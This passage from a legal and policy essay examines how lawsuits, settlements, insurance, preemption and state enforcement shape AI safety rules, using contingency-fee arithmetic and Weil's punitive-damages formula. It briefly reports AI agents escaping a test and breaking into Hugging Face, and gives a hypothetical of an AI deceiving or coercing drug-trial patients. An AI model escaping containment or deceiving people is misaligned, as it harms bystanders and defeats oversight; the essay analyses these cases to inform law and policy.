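
California had already obtained a rule about releases without suing. OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and in 2025 it wanted to turn its business into a company that could pay investors unlimited returns. California's attorney general supervises charitable assets and could have sued to block the change. According to Florida's complaint, half of a $40 billion investment from SoftBank depended on OpenAI removing its cap on profits by early 2026. The attorney general's consent was therefore worth up to $20 billion to OpenAI, far more than most plaintiffs could threaten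 to win.

Attorney General Rob Bonta cleared the restructuring that October in return for binding commitments. One requires an internal committee to review the safety and security of each model, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026). The committee can stop a release even if the model meets OpenAI's own risk thresholds. California could ask for this safety rule without waiting for someone to be hurt. None of the private suits has produced anything comparable.

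The agreement has limits. It binds only OpenAI, and Bonta had leverage only because a charity controlled the company and needed approval by a deadline. The committee's members are directors of OpenAI's own nonprofit. In May 2026 a coalition of more than 50 labor, philanthropic and civic organizations asked Bonta to revisit the deal, arguing that it failed to protect the nonprofit's mission and assets (Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026)). Two months later, one of the models involved in the Hugging Face break-in was still unreleased, so a power to block its release would not have prevented the attack.

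## Money, experience and delay on each side of a lawsuit

California got its rule on model releases because OpenAI needed the attorney general's consent by a deadline. An injured user has no comparable leverage and usually has far less money than the developer. Developers might therefore outspend the people who sue them, settle the cases that threaten them, and end up with rules that leave their safety practices unchanged.

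Two other factors could explain the same rules. Lawsuits may depend on existing legal rights, so rules appear only where the law already makes an act a violation and offers a way to calculate damages. Or they may depend on visible injuries, so rules appear only where somebody was hurt and can prove the cause.

| Explanation | If plaintiffs had more money | Where safety-relevant rules should appear |
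|---|---|---|
| Unequal resources | Rules would start to cover testing and design | In suits where plaintiffs can match the developer's spending |
| Existing legal rights | Plaintiffs would win larger sums for the same violations | Where the law already treats the unsafe act as a violation |
| Visible injuries | Lawyers would take more cases over deaths and injuries | Around harms that left a victim and a record |

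The copyright suits count against the first explanation, money, because well-funded plaintiffs mainly got a rule about where developers get their books. The families suing over chatbots have much less money, yet they are asking for changes relevant to safety. Existing rights explain the copyright result well, but they don't explain the families' suits, in which no statute fixes the damages. Injuries explain only the families' suits. Money could still matter a good deal by determining which injured people find a lawyer and how long they can continue their suits.

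### Which cases a lawyer takes

Most injured people cannot pay a lawyer by the hour, so in the United States they usually sign a contingency-fee agreement, under which the lawyer advances the costs, takes a share of any recovery (often a third), and gets nothing if the case fails.

Suppose the parents of a teenager who died have a 30% chance of recovering $15 million. A one-third fee would be $5 million, so the case is worth $1.5 million to the lawyer on average, and that is the most the lawyer can sensibly spend on it in time and expenses. In general, a case is worth taking if

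K < f × p × J,

where K is the cost of the work, f the lawyer's share, p the chance of winning and J the damages. With made-up but plausible chances, a lawyer would value four possible cases against the same developer like this:

| Claim | Damages | Chance of winning | Most work the fee justifies |
|---|---|---|---|
| A death, with chat logs | $15 million | 30% | $1.5 million |
| The same death, without logs | $15 million | 5% | $250,000 |
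| Bad tax advice that cost 300,000 users $50 each | $15 million | 2% | $100,000 |
| A dangerous test that happened to hurt nobody | None | None | Nothing |

Chat logs are valuable evidence because they show jurors exactly what the chatbot wrote in the hours before the death. The taxpayers have logs too, but each taxpayer asked different questions and relied on different answers, so a judge might well refuse to let them sue as a class. The lawyer turns down the last case even if the test had a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing 10,000 people, which is one death on average.

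Ruiz should be able to find a lawyer. On her own estimate of a 60% chance of winning $2 million, the lawyer's fee would average $400,000, which is more than the $250,000 cost of a trial. If a user lost only $20,000 to the same fault, the average fee would be $4,000, and no lawyer would take that case on its own.

None of these figures depends on how rich the lawyer is, so giving plaintiffs' firms more money wouldn't make the tax case or the dangerous test worth taking. Wealth matters for the cases already worth taking, because even the best one has a 70% chance of losing up to $1.5 million, which could ruin a lawyer working alone. If the outcomes were independent, a firm with 20 such cases would lose all of them less than 0.1% of the time.

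### What a developer can buy

A developer can spend money to make a case less attractive to the plaintiff's lawyer, for example by challenging the plaintiff's experts. Since *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), federal judges have had to exclude expert testimony that rests on unreliable methods, and a plaintiff who loses her only expert on causation usually loses the case. If the developer's experts and motions cut the teenager's chance of winning from 30% to 20%, the most work a lawyer can justify putting into the case falls from $1.5 million to $1 million.

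Long fights over discovery have a similar effect. Delay, which Wilf-Townsend thinks protects the industry, also hurts the individual lawyer, who has to pay for the work years before any fee arrives. Say the lawyer needs a return of 15% a year. A fee worth $1.5 million on average is worth $1.13 million today if it arrives in two years, and only $650,000 if it arrives in six. With the lower chance of winning as well, the figure drops to about $430,000, even if the developer never wins an important ruling.

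Some spending on a legal defense makes the product safer. Lena Kempe, the technology lawyer who drew lessons from the copyright rulings for Bloomberg Government, advises developers to test their models for harmful outputs and keep the results, which are a "crucial defense" if someone sues. But she also advises that developers can require business customers to indemnify them, meaning cover their losses, if the customers modify a model or use it for something high-risk such as mental health. Under such a contract, Ruiz would be owed the same amount, but the company that built the underlying model would bear less of the loss and have less reason to prevent it.

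Confidential settlements make the next case harder to value. If lawyers for earlier families can't tell a new family's lawyer how much similar claims settled for, the new lawyer has to guess at J. Such secrecy is normal in mass litigation. Burch (2020) counted 34 federal multidistrict proceedings that ended in private settlements, and the terms were public in only ten.

Arbitration clauses are probably a developer's cheapest protection, since it only has to write one into its terms of service. In *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* (2011), the Supreme Court held that companies can make customers arbitrate one by one, even where the clause would have been unenforceable under state law. The 300,000 taxpayers would then each have to arbitrate a $50 claim alone. Plaintiffs' lawyers have partly countered this by filing thousands of arbitrations at once, which leaves the company with the fees. In 2020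 Judge Alsup, who later decided *Bartz*, ordered the delivery company DoorDash to arbitrate separately with more than 5,000 couriers, at a cost of over $9 million in fees alone.

These arbitration clauses generally don't bind people who never accepted the terms, such as a stalker's victim or a state government, and minors can usually get out of contracts they signed. If developers enforce the clauses widely, court rulings will tend to concern children and bystanders rather than adult users like Ruiz. Money only partly explains this, because even a rich user who clicked "accept" may have to arbitrate.

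### Changing the law outside court

The largest effort to change AI law outside court is the campaign to preempt state laws. The Trump administration and part of the industry support this campaign.

President Trump signed an executive order in December 2025 that told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also cut off states with "onerous" AI laws from some broadband funding. In July 2026 the FTC sought comment on a policy statement under which federal law would override state AI laws like Colorado's wherever the two conflict. The privacy group EPIC argues that neither the president nor the FTC has the power to override state law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). None of these measures is a statute, and in late November it was still unclear whether the task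 force or the FTC would obtain a court ruling before Congress acted.

Colorado replaced its 2024 AI Act after Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department both sued over it. The governor signed the new version, which is based mainly on notices, in May 2026, before any court had ruled. Broadband Breakfast quotes EPIC's complaint that it removes "many important safety and testing requirements". This is the best evidence so far for the resource explanation, since plaintiffs with ample money helped turn a rule about testing into a rule about disclosure. But Colorado's legislators had already postponed the act in 2025, so they might have weakened it anyway.

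Support in Congress for preempting state AI laws has weakened. Three Republicans and three Democrats sponsored the FRONTIER Act, which went to committee on 23 July, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan describes a version that would have stopped states from imposing new duties on developers for outside audits, incident reporting and transparency about catastrophic risk. It was aimed at laws like those in California, New York and Illinois. In November Trahan instead proposed a federal floor, which would leave stronger state laws in place. Democrats take control of the House in January.

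Even the July version left generally applicable laws in place, so Ruiz could still have sued for negligence. The states would have lost statutory duties that lawsuits seldom create, such as regular outside audits, and more would have depended on lawsuits. A court could also read such a bill more broadly than its sponsors intend. The cigarette-label law in *Cipollone* blocked many of the smokers' claims, but it had no clause protecting those claims as explicitly as the FRONTIER Act does.

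A federal law can preempt state laws and still set strong rules. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called another bill, the Great American AI Act, the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but judged it harmful on balance because it would override so many state laws. Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states* reports that Senator Marsha Blackburn's draft would create a single federal rulebook, impose a duty of care on developers and end Section 230. A developer might prefer 50 different state laws to a federal law with those terms.

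The industry has also spent heavily on elections, on both sides of the debate over AI regulation. AI super PACs, which can spend unlimited sums on campaigns but can't give money to candidates, spent $79 million across 68 congressional seats in the 2026 midterms, according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). The largest network, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and a national law that overrides the states'. Its main donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Its rival, Public First, has significant backing from Anthropic and wants stronger safeguards.

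The networks' biggest fight was over Alex Bores, a co-author of New York's RAISE Act who ran in a Democratic primary for Congress. Leading the Future spent over $8.1 million opposing him, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost, but to a candidate who had also campaigned on AI safety. After that the networks grew cautious. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) found in late October that only 5% of the networks' direct spending had gone to contested general election races.

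Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, reported that most Republicans whom either network backed in close races lost, and that Democrats won control of Congress. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had conceded in October that AI money in politics wasn't working. The money may still have effects that election results don't show, such as a legislator softening an AI bill to avoid being targeted as Bores was. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, argues that the cryptocurrency industry's super PACs get much of their leverage from lawmakers' fear of them, and that their losses have weakened that leverage.

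### Funders, nonprofits and states

Plaintiffs can get money from litigation funders as well as from their lawyers. A funder is an investor who pays some of a case's costs in return for a share of the recovery, and usually loses the money if the case fails. Funders make it easier for a small firm to survive a six-year case. But most of them want a financial return, and an order to add a confirmation prompt produces no money to share, so they tend to choose the same cases as contingency-fee lawyers.

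A few backers fund lawsuits for reasons other than profit. The investor Peter Thiel spent about $10 million supporting suits against the news site Gawker, including one by the wrestler Hulk Hogan over a sex tape. In 2016 a jury awarded Hogan $140 million and Gawker went bankrupt. A philanthropist could fund suits against AI developers in the same way. But Thiel still needed a plaintiff with a recognized legal claim and an obvious injury, and he could not have sued over articles that only might have hurt someone, however much he spent.

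Nonprofits can also take cases that don't pay. Tech Justice Law and its co-counsel filed four suits against OpenAI in San Francisco on 14 October 2026, after a dozen earlier ones, according to Bernard and Hendrix. But each suit has an individual client who can settle for money, whereas the ACLU was itself a plaintiff against Clearview.

States bring claims that no private lawyer would want. The eight states that sued OpenAI in October complain about bad tax advice and harm to critical thinking, among other things. Because they share outside counsel, they can spread the cost of one set of experts and one investigation over eight cases, which gives a small state some of the advantages of a repeat player.

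How states pay outside lawyers affects the remedies they seek. Mississippi gave its private lawyers a share of the tobacco money. A firm paid this way earns more from penalties than from a well-drafted rule on testing. In 2010 California's supreme court allowed local governments to hire lawyers on contingency in the lead-paint case, provided that government lawyers kept control of the case, including the decision to settle. In an AI case, that safeguard helps only if government lawyers know enough about the technology to overrule the outside lawyers.

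### The lawyers who lead mass litigation

When thousands of injured people sue the same company, each plaintiff's own lawyer loses much of the control over the case. The judge in a multidistrict litigation appoints a few lead lawyers to run discovery and negotiate for everyone. The lead lawyers earn a common-benefit fee, an extra payment for work that helped all the plaintiffs.

*Repeat Players in Multidistrict Litigation* (Burch and Williams, 2017) identified the lead lawyers in 73 proceedings over products and sales practices, which together covered about 312,500 cases. On the plaintiffs' side, lawyers who led more than once held 63% of the 1,221 leadership positions, and 50 people held 30%. On the defense side, firms that appeared repeatedly held 82% of the positions. Plaintiffs in these proceedings had experienced lawyers, so inexperience can't explain any bad results.

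Burch and Williams then examined the 13 settlements they could obtain from cases that were not class actions. All 13 allowed the defendant to withdraw if too few plaintiffs accepted. The makers of the painkiller Vioxx required 85% to accept, and in a case over the bone drug Fosamax a single refusal could void the deal. Many required lawyers to recommend the offer to all their clients, and some required them to stop representing anyone who refused. Nearly all contained terms that increased the lead lawyers' fees.

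The worst example was the litigation over Propulsid, a heartburn drug. Under the first settlement, in 2004, a panel of doctors reviewed the claims, and only 32 of 4,245 plaintiffs qualified for payment. They received a total of about $3.7 million. The lead lawyers received $22.5 million, and the manufacturer, Johnson & Johnson, got $40 million back. The court based the lawyers' fee on the money set aside for plaintiffs rather than the amount paid to them, and no one objected.

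The concern is that the leaders on both sides trade favors. The defendant wants to end all the cases at once, and the plaintiffs' lawyers want their fees. If the fees come out of the plaintiffs' share, the defendant can agree to them at no cost and ask for something in return. Burch's *Monopolies in Multidistrict Litigation* objects more broadly that a judge who appoints lead lawyers gives them total control over other people's claims.

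The evidence for harm to plaintiffs is incomplete. Most claims in Propulsid may have been weak, and Burch and Williams acknowledge they can't tell whether other lawyers would have done better, because there are few settlements to compare. Another 21 proceedings had settled on confidential terms. Burch and Williams looked for terms on closure, fees, leftover money and late claims, so their study doesn't show how often lead lawyers asked a company to change its product.

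Bradt and Rave (2019), in *It's Good to Have the "Haves" on Your Side*, defend the lead lawyers. They point out that Galanter considered experience a bigger advantage than wealth, and that grouping cases gives injured people both. Without multidistrict litigation, most of these plaintiffs would face the company alone. Grouping also lets plaintiffs offer the company an end to all the cases, which is the most valuable thing they have to sell. A company that settles 950 of 1,000 cases still needs its experts and lawyers for the other 50, so it will pay extra to end them all. The plaintiffs' lawyers can't offer this if they compete with each other instead of cooperating.

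Bradt and Rave are probably right that most plaintiffs get more money this way. Smokers' lawyers worked alone for forty years and collected nothing. Their argument is weaker when it comes to legal rules, because a company that pays to end the remaining cases also prevents the rulings those cases could have produced. Two of the 13 settlements, over a birth-control pill and a surgical mesh, required every plaintiff with a trial date to accept. On those terms, OpenAI could settle the coordinated suits in San Francisco only if every family with a trial date agreed, so a family that wanted a public verdict could block payment to all the others.

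## Risks that have not yet injured anyone

A test with a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing 10,000 people gives a lawyer nothing to sue over unless it goes wrong. If it does go wrong, the damage may be more than any company can pay. Both problems would remain even if plaintiffs had more money.

### Losses larger than the developer

Suppose the way a developer tests its agents carries a 0.01% chance each year of a $10 trillion catastrophe. Better isolation would cost $80 million a year and halve that chance, preventing $500 million of expected harm. Strict liability would make the developer pay for any harm it causes, however careful it was, but the developer is worth $1 trillion and can't lose more than that. Its expected loss would be $100 million a year without the isolation and $50 million with it, so it would be spending $80 million to save $50 million.

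Shavell (1986) argued in *The Judgment Proof Problem* that people and companies may take too little care when they could cause more harm than their assets can cover. A person with $30,000 treats a $100,000 liability like a $30,000 one. An electric utility worth $100 million may build a nuclear plant that could cause billions in losses, and then spend too little on running it safely. Let x be the cost of care, p(x) the chance of an accident, L the loss and y the company's assets, which are less than L. Society is best off if the company minimizes x + p(x)L, but a company that is indifferent to risk minimizes x + p(x)y.

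The problem is smaller under negligence law, because a company that takes reasonable care owes nothing. Spending $80 million on isolation would then remove the developer's entire $100 million expected loss, so the developer would do it. *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) uses this argument to defend negligence against strict liability for the largest AI risks. The argument depends on the developer trusting the courts to recognize reasonable care. If the developer expected a jury to blame it half the time anyway, isolation would cost it $105 million in total, including expected damages, and it would again choose not to isolate.

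A company facing ruin may also become more reckless. Ramakrishnan points out that a developer that has caused a disaster but not yet lost the lawsuit has reason to gamble on risky projects, because only a very large profit could save it.

Plaintiffs must also prove causation. If criminals attack a hospital with a model whose weights anyone can download, the hospital may never find out which model they used. If the developer keeps the model on its own servers, its logs could identify the model. The need to prove causation can therefore protect developers who release weights from liability, even though releasing them is riskier. Under negligence law, however, a jury might count that choice against the developer.

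Developers can still owe large damages for harms they are able to pay for. RAND's *U.S. Tort Liability for Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Damages*, which Ramakrishnan wrote with Gregory Smith and Conor Downey in 2024, found that developers face a considerable risk of liability, especially if they release models without rigorous safety procedures. It also found that states may differ widely on whether a developer is liable when someone else misuses its model.

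### Charging for the catastrophe in smaller cases

Gabriel Weil, the law professor who warned that nobody may be liable for a rogue agent's acts, wants courts to make AI developers pay for the risk of a catastrophe before one happens. Courts would award punitive damages, which a defendant pays on top of compensation, in cases where a smaller harm reveals the larger risk. Weil's *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* gives the example of an AI system running a trial of a risky drug. It can't recruit enough patients honestly, so it deceives or coerces some of them, and they fall ill and sue. The developer had presumably thought the system was safe to deploy, and a more capable system with the same fault might have done something far worse.

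The extra damages in one plaintiff's case are

S = N × (CP/CT) × (EP/EA).

N is the expected harm for which no one could ever collect damages in court. CP is the plaintiff's compensation, and CT is all the compensable harm the developer should have expected to cause. EP measures how much precautions against the plaintiff's kind of injury also reduce the catastrophic risk. It is 1 if precautions that halve the injury also halve the risk, and 0.2 if they cut the risk by only 10%. EA is the average of that measure over all compensable injuries.

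Suppose the testing practice also has a 10% chance each year of a smaller accident, in which agents do $50 million of damage to another company's servers. Suppose too that none of the $10 trillion could be collected, since there may be no working courts after such a catastrophe. N is then 0.01% of $10 trillion, or $1 billion a year. CP is $50 million and CT is 10% of that, or $5 million, so CP/CT is 10. With only one kind of accident, EP equals EA. The server company would receive $10 billion on top of its $50 million. The developer would pay that $10 billion about once a decade, for an average of $1 billion a year, which equals N.

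The formula is hard to game. If the developer prevented nine in ten of the smaller accidents but left the catastrophic risk unchanged, punitive damages in each remaining case would be $100 billion, and its expected punitive damages would stay the same. Reducing the catastrophic risk would lower them even if the smaller accidents continued. But a developer that prevented every smaller accident would never pay punitive damages for the catastrophic risk.

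Current law is far from this. Weil's *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* acknowledges that punitive damages require malice or recklessness, and that no court has based them on a catastrophe that didn't happen. Weil thinks state courts have the power to change both rules, but that the change is more likely to come through legislation.

Legislation can't remove the constitutional limits on punitive damages. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would satisfy due process. The ratio in the example is 200 to 1. A ratio of nine to one would limit the punitive award to $450 million.

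| Yearly chance of the smaller accident | Extra damages needed per case | Share of the missing $1 billion a year that a nine-to-one award would recover |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | $2 billion | 22.5% |
| 10% | $10 billion | 4.5% |
| 1% | $100 billion | 0.45% |

Weil's best precedent is probably *TXO v. Alliance Resources* (1993), in which the Court upheld $10 million in punitive damages on $19,000 of actual loss, partly because the defendant's scheme could have cost its victim far more. But in *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), the Court explained that only potential harm to the plaintiff counts. Most of the harm from a worldwide catastrophe would therefore not count in the server company's suit, because the company would bear only a tiny part of it.

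The last row of the table shows a problem that would remain even without these limits. If small accidents are rare, the sum owed in each case becomes so large that many developers couldn't pay it, which is Shavell's problem again. Weil concedes that the proposal works poorly if developers expect few small accidents.

Someone would also have to estimate N. If experts put the yearly chance of catastrophe between 0.001% and 0.1%, the award in the example could range from $1 billion to $100 billion. Weil suggests listing the ways a system could cause a catastrophe, then testing whether it is capable of each one and how likely it would be to do it. Jurors would have to use what the developer knew or should have known at the time, not what the accident revealed. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, replies that other forms of AI governance face the same difficulty.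 That is true, but it also helps the case for regulation. If someone can estimate the $1 billion well enough for a verdict, a legislature could charge the developer that amount every year without waiting for an accident.

Weil also wants strict liability, arguing that negligence law can't treat the decision to release a model as careless in itself. Ramakrishnan disagrees and cites *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), in which Pennsylvania's supreme court held that a drug company can be negligent for selling a drug too harmful for anyone to use. Ramakrishnan also found no AI developer that had defended itself by calling its model's misbehavior impossible to predict or prevent. The developers all said they had taken reasonable precautions.

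### What insurers exclude and what they require

Insurance could in theory make a developer pay for a risk larger than its assets. At a fair price, full cover for the $10 trillion loss would cost $1 billion a year. The developer wouldn't buy it voluntarily, because nine-tenths of the premium would pay for losses it would never bear. Weil therefore wants the law to require insurance that increases with a system's dangerous capabilities, so that a more cautious company, the insurer, would have to approve training or release.

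Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, found that compulsory insurance improves safety if the insurer can observe how careful the company is. If the insurer can't, the premium doesn't reward care, and the company may take less care than if its own assets were at stake. The alternative, requiring companies to hold a minimum level of assets, can shut out small companies that could have paid for the harm they were likely to cause.

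CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) reports that more than 60 insurers filed to exclude AI from their policies this year, and that state regulators had approved over 80% of such requests from large insurers' subsidiaries. These exclusions mainly affect businesses that use AI. A few insurers offer conditional cover. Beazley asks customers how they govern their AI systems, and Munich Re insures a mortgage-screening tool that it evaluated itself. But the specialist policies have limits of $25 million to $50 million. OpenAI reportedly has about $300 million of cover, which is 0.003% of the loss in the example.

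A single faulty model could also produce thousands of claims at once, so an insurer can't rely on most of its customers having no claims in a given year. CSIS suggests that Congress prepare a layered federal scheme, modeled on the Price-Anderson Act for nuclear accidents, for losses too large for private insurers. Under that act, private insurance pays first, followed by a pool that all reactor operators fund. Such a scheme would help compensate victims, but it would make developers more careful only if their contributions depended on their precautions.

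Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, doubt that insurers can do this, judging by insurers' experience with hacking. Cyber insurers relied on questionnaires that missed technical details, and set most premiums by a customer's revenue or industry, so better security seldom earned a discount. They didn't foresee the surge in ransomware in 2019 and 2020. The lawyers they provided after an attack sometimes kept investigators from recording which safeguards had been in place, in case a plaintiff obtained the record. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* is more hopeful and credits insurers' worries with making multi-factor authentication standard. Both accounts can be right, because insurers can spread a precaution that engineers already understand, but there is much less agreement on how to keep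 an advanced agent under control.

### Inexpert juries and expensive courts

Several critics think lawsuits shouldn't be the main way to govern AI, even for risks that developers could pay for. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) objects that judges and juries with no special knowledge would write the first real standards for AI, and that the "peculiar facts" of whichever cases reached court would determine what those standards covered. Plaintiffs would sue the richest company involved, which isn't always the one most at fault. One bad ruling could set American developers back by months in their competition with China.

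Ball's main concern is misuse by customers. Nobody can sue a telephone company because a swindler used its lines, and AI may become just as basic to the economy. Ball proposes that the government license private bodies to set safety standards and audit developers once a year. Developers that chose to join and passed the audit would be immune from tort suits over other people's misuse, unless they had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. The immunity wouldn't apply if a model escaped from a test and defrauded strangers, and Ball thought few people would dispute the developer's liability for that. A year later, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face.

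The R Street Institute, a think tank that favors free markets, objects mainly to the cost of litigation. Its *America’s Litigation Addiction Threatens Its AI Leadership* estimates that lawyers and administration take 70 to 80 cents of every dollar of tort spending. That is higher than Ball's estimate of about half and the 58% in the asbestos litigation. R Street also argues that years of discovery and appeals favor large companies, and that confidentiality hides information other developers could have learned from. It prefers disclosure rules that get stricter as the risk increases, industry standards, and supervised trials of new products.

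The worry about juries is probably overstated. They already decide cases about surgery with help from expert witnesses. In the malpractice files, plaintiffs won at trial far more often when the reviewing physicians found an error, although the reviewers knew the outcomes. A verdict also sets no rule for other developers. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) argues that voluntary AI safety standards already have legal force through negligence law, so jurors would not have to invent their own.

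High overhead is a serious failing in a system meant to compensate people, but it is weaker evidence that the system fails to deter harm, because when a precaution prevents an injury there is no payment to count. Ball's point about peculiar facts is harder to answer. The early injury suits mostly concern suicides and delusions, so the first rulings will be about conversations with vulnerable people, whether or not those are the largest risk.

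Ramakrishnan also objects that liability gives developers a reason not to look for dangers. An internal report that a model might help someone make a weapon is evidence that the developer knew of the danger, and could lead to punitive damages. This matters more for AI than for most products because so much of the expertise is inside the companies. In 2024 Ramakrishnan argued that tort law was the best way to regulate AI. By 2026 highly dangerous capabilities were emerging, and Ramakrishnan now considers regulation before harm occurs urgently necessary. Chen et al. also find support for regulation in an economic model, where charging developers more than the actual harm in ordinary accidents can be beneficial, but regulation can do better at limiting extreme risks.

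### Legal tools that don't wait for an injury

In *Negligence Without Harm* (2022), Yehuda Adar and Ronen Perry argue that a plaintiff should have to prove harm to get compensation, but not for every other remedy for carelessness. A court could then order a developer to fix its test environment before anything escaped from it. The size of the possible loss and the developer's assets would matter much less, because the order would require a precaution instead of a payment.

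Finding a plaintiff would still be difficult. The Supreme Court accepted in *TransUnion* that a risk of future harm can support a request for an injunction if the risk is imminent and substantial. A 0.01% yearly chance of a catastrophe that threatens everyone would probably be too speculative, as the firefighters' increased risk was in the 2026 asbestos case. A state avoids the federal test by suing in its own courts under its own laws.

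Courts have so far issued only narrow injunctions against AI developers. The San Francisco order kept an alleged stalker's ChatGPT account blocked to protect one woman from further harm. California's suit over the July break-in seeks a much broader order, but the state filed it only in November.

Consumer-protection suits over safety claims have gone further, because the state has to prove that a statement was misleading, not that anyone was injured. In 2024 Texas settled with Pieces Technologies, whose AI summarizes patients' records for hospitals, over allegedly inaccurate claims about how rarely the product made things up. The company denied wrongdoing and agreed to disclose more about its product's accuracy and risks. Ten states have since sued OpenAI, partly over its safety claims. The usual weakness of these suits is that a company can comply by promising less. California's SB 53 makes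 that harder for large developers, because it requires them to publish and follow a safety framework, which they can't simply withdraw.

An outside audit deals best with Ramakrishnan's objection, because someone other than the developer inspects the work. It also requires no estimate of how likely a catastrophe is. Meta accepted an auditor in its settlement over teenage users, but that auditor checks time limits and age estimates on social media apps, not the safety of AI models. OpenAI's 2025 agreement with California relies on a committee of its own nonprofit's directors rather than an outside auditor. The states suing OpenAI could ask for an outside audit of how it tests and contains its models as a condition of settling, and OpenAI could agree even if no judge had the power to order one.
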